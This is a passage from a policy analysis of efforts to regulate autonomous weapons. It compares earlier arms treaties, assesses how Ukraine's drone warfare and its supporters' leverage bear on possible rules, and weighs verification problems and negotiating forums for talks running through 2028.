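| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | December 1997 | 14 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | December 2008 | 22 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | December 2016 | July 2017 | September 2017 | 9 |

The organizers worked with governments that already accepted the goal, set a deadline and did not let one country block the result. In 1997 the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before some of the rules took effect. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. The negotiators of the cluster munition treaty compromised more with American allies, whose forces may still take part in joint operations with countries that use the weapon.

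The treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions do not bind the countries most likely to fight large wars, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither. Russia could therefore mine Ukraine, and the United States could send Ukraine cluster shells, without breaking either treaty. But companies in countries outside the treaties stopped making cluster munitions, and the United States largely stopped using antipersonnel mines after 1991. A treaty can still affect major powers that don't join it, though these two did not stop such powers from returning to the banned weapons when the war in Ukraine made them useful.

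Project Ploughshares belongs to the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons but doubts that the mine treaty will be easy to copy. A mine is a single object with one purpose, while autonomy is spread across sensors, drones and command software. It argues that few governments want to prohibit what they regard as the future of warfare. Mine campaigners could also cite a 1996 Red Cross study, endorsed by dozens of senior officers, that found mines had limited military value, and it would be hard to find as many officers who would say that about drones in Ukraine.

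### What changes when the user has many friends

When a widely supported country is at war, its supporters may avoid criticizing it for fear of helping the enemy. But they also supply it with money, weapons and intelligence, so a private request from them may influence it more than a public protest by its opponents. The country also has a reputation to protect. Ukraine has supported UN resolutions that emphasize the human role in the use of force, according to Mako. Openly using weapons that hunt people would make it look inconsistent.

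Ukraine's supporters are likely to have the most influence over its practices during the war, when they are least inclined to use it. After the war, they would feel freer to criticize Ukraine, but it would need their weapons less. Its drone makers would also be looking for foreign customers and could lobby against limits on what they sell.

Governments have often attached conditions to military aid. Ukraine gave written assurances about where it would use American cluster munitions. The Biden administration also barred Ukraine from firing American missiles deep into Russia, then relaxed the limit in stages during 2024. A supplier can therefore restrict how a friendly army fights, but, as with the missiles, the limits may not last once the supplier worries about losing the war.

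It is less clear whether any supplier has asked Ukraine to keep a person in the decision to attack, since governments could make such a request privately. Such a condition would work best for imported software, because the maker could leave out target selection or withhold an update. It would have less effect on drones that Ukraine builds from commercial parts. Britain and Denmark also want Ukraine's battlefield data, so they may hesitate to demand much from Ukraine.

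Supporters could also declare that they don't regard Ukraine's conduct as a precedent. Western governments tried this over Kosovo. When the United States recognized Kosovo's independence in 2008, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said it was not a precedent for any other situation. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, cited it anyway in 2014 to justify annexing Crimea. A declaration can't stop an opponent from citing the example, but it could make clear that the supporters' silence does not mean they accept the practice as lawful, which matters in customary law.

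Supporting states can go further and object formally. Norway and others objected to Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty and kept supporting its defense, but an objection to autonomous attacks would have to rest on more general rules than that treaty's.

Reporting duties are common in arms treaties. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty report every year on their stockpiles and clearance work, and a CCW protocol requires armies to record, as far as practicable, where they use explosive weapons. Members of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but they don't have to publish the result. For autonomous weapons, a useful report would list how often software chose the target, what it was set to find and what the weapon hit. Ukraine could give a delayed version to trusted governments without revealing to Russia where its units were.

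Talks timed to a ceasefire have some precedent too. Governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol against gas seven years after the First World War ended. The ceasefire in the Donbas before 2022 restricted drones, but it was violated repeatedly, which is a reason to be wary of relying on such terms. A ceasefire agreement could bind both Russia and Ukraine, which would address Ukraine's fear of restraining only itself. But the rule would then depend on a ceasefire that may come late, prove fragile or never happen.

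### Rules that practice has and hasn't overtaken

Possible rules differ in how much armies would have to give up. The table compares four that governments or analysts have discussed.

| Possible rule | Current practice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all autonomous weapons | Armies already rely on some, especially for air defense | It would remove weapons that protect cities and ships |
| Ban those that target people | A few reported cases, none well documented | Vehicles and buildings contain people |
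| Limit the area and duration of an attack | Armies set such limits themselves | Governments must agree on numbers or a standard |
| Require testing | Some armies already do, by their own standards | Software changes quickly |

A full ban that includes defensive weapons has been out of reach for decades. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles, and some of Ukraine's interceptors reportedly do much the same against Shahed drones. Klare reported that Austria and New Zealand were among the countries that wanted a total ban in 2021. In October 2026, according to Løvold, both sponsored a plan for negotiations that named no specific prohibitions. The plan was mainly about procedure, so it doesn't prove that they had lowered their aims.

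Current military practice conflicts less with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Ukraine denies fielding such weapons, and by one account its domestic rule is close to the worldwide ban that the ICRC and campaigners want. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots regards the omission of this ban from the draft text as a critical gap.

Such a ban would still be difficult to apply. Software that attacks only trucks will kill their drivers, so the rule would have to restrict what the software is designed to target, rather than who dies. One reason to negotiate the ban soon is that armies may have more to lose from it as target recognition improves, since drones in Ukraine are often used to hunt soldiers on foot.

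Limits on area and duration reduce the number of people a weapon can encounter. Suppose a drone searches at 60 kilometers an hour and its camera covers a strip 100 meters wide. It searches 1 square kilometer in ten minutes and 6 in an hour. With 20 civilians per square kilometer, it would pass over about 20 people in ten minutes and 120 in an hour. In a city, it would pass over far more people in the same time, so a single time limit for all places would be a poor rule.

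Ukraine's reported test could still be lawful under these limits, because its drones flew for about ten minutes to a chosen part of the front. Armies might therefore accept the rule more easily, but governments that object to machines choosing people as targets would be agreeing to regulate a practice they wanted to prohibit.

Mako prefers international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability to a full ban, which he thinks adversaries would ignore or evade. Testing standards would disrupt current practice least. They would also help the army that applies them, because software mistakes endanger its own soldiers.

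Good tests take time, however. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* realistic trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it wrongly attacks less than 1 percent of the time therefore requires about 300 trials without an error. Mako notes that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week of the weapon's approval. Each major update would require new trials, which armies at war would want to skip.

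Governments could combine these rules. At an informal consultation before the 2026 sessions, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons as well as those that don't allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Testing would then help decide which weapons were prohibited, and limits on time and place would apply to the rest.

### Verification and the fear of restraining only oneself

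Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it selects its own targets, and its owner could install different software after they leave. Monitoring would therefore depend more on records and wreckage. Code like that found in Russian drones could help reveal violations of a ban on targeting people, though an army could encrypt its software or make it erase itself.

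Governments could require each weapon to keep a protected record of its software version, its instructions and the images it used in each attack. The records would survive only if the drone sent them back, returned or stored them somewhere that withstood the explosion. An army would also have to hand them over, which it would be most reluctant to do after a mistake.

Imperfect verification matters less when cheating brings little advantage. Compared with a situation in which both sides have the weapon, a state gains *B* if both hold back and loses *L* if only the other side cheats. If *p* is the chance that the other side cheats, restraint is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is four times the benefit, the state must believe that the chance of cheating is below 20 percent. If the two are equal, it can accept a risk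 of up to 50 percent. The calculation leaves out the state's own temptation to cheat.

Negotiators can try to reduce the harm to a country whose enemy cheats, as well as the chance of cheating. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave armies with piloted drones and automated defenses, so the side that obeyed it would not be helpless. Many members of the Geneva Protocol instead reserved the right to answer gas with gas. A similar reservation could reassure Ukraine, but after one disputed violation both sides might consider themselves free to use autonomous weapons.

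Negotiators would also have to decide whether members could withdraw during a war. Countries near Russia might refuse to join another treaty that, like the Mine Ban Treaty, doesn't allow this. Allowing it would bring in more members, but it would free them from the rule when they most wanted to break it.

### The 2027 and 2028 talks and the alternatives

The November 2026 compromise gave CCW experts two years to draft an instrument by consensus. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that negotiators defended it as better than nothing. It is a small advance on the 2021 mandate because the experts now have to elaborate "an instrument" instead of "possible measures." Supporters of a treaty can build on this change, but Russia and the United States can still block the result in 2028.

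The CCW is functioning poorly. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and members had struggled to find a chair, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). After the November conference, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for moving the issue to another forum. Russia says that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work, so at least one of Ukraine's main supporters may be reluctant to leave.

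Article 8 of the CCW offers one alternative. Any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of members agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 and says the conference would be open to all states. By September 2026, 70 members had supported moving to negotiations, though not all of them would necessarily use this procedure over Russian and American objections. Article 8 also says that members adopt new protocols in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus, so Russia could claim a veto at the conference too.

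Klare reported that Brazil, Chile and Mexico were ready in 2021 to consider a path outside the CCW, and identified the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, as one possibility. The Assembly launched the talks that produced the nuclear weapons ban. That treaty came quickly, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

The way governments negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, might suit autonomous weapons better. They first worked on the text under a consensus rule, so the major exporters helped shape it. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013, supporters took it to the General Assembly, which approved it days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could likewise work on the text in Geneva until 2028 and take it to the Assembly if one or two countries block it. But the United States,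 which voted for the Arms Trade Treaty, might oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States could also use the time in Geneva to remove the provisions that matter most, as happened in September 2026.

A separate treaty process, like those on mines and cluster munitions, would give willing governments the most control over the text. They could include a ban on targeting people and finish within two years, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away at first. Waiting for those countries is also risky, because armies may adopt many more autonomous weapons by the end of 2028.

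Ukraine's decision on whether to join would be especially important in a process without Russia. If Ukraine joined, it could show that a country under attack can accept limits, and its supporters would find it easier to accept them too. But Ukraine ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in 2005 while Russia stayed out, and in 2025 Ukraine announced that it could no longer accept being bound by rules that did not bind Russia.
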